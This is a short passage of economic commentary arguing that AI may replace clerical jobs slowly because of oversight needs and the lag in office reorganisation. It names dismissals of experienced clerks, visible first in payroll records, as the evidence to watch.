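The better argument that clerical jobs will disappear slowly holds even if AI is capable. Someone has to check the work, rewrite the rules and answer for mistakes, and an office must reorganise before small time savings add up to a whole job. AT&T took decades to replace its operators with machines that already worked. Lichtenberg also mentions sceptics who think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, a more capable agent would not by itself lead to dismissals.

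The two sides disagree mostly about how fast firms reorganise, so the main evidence to watch for is job losses among experienced clerks. Until June 2026, firms had adjusted by hiring fewer beginners. If they began to dismiss established staff, more people would leave exposed jobs, and payroll records would show the increase within months, well before the official survey did.
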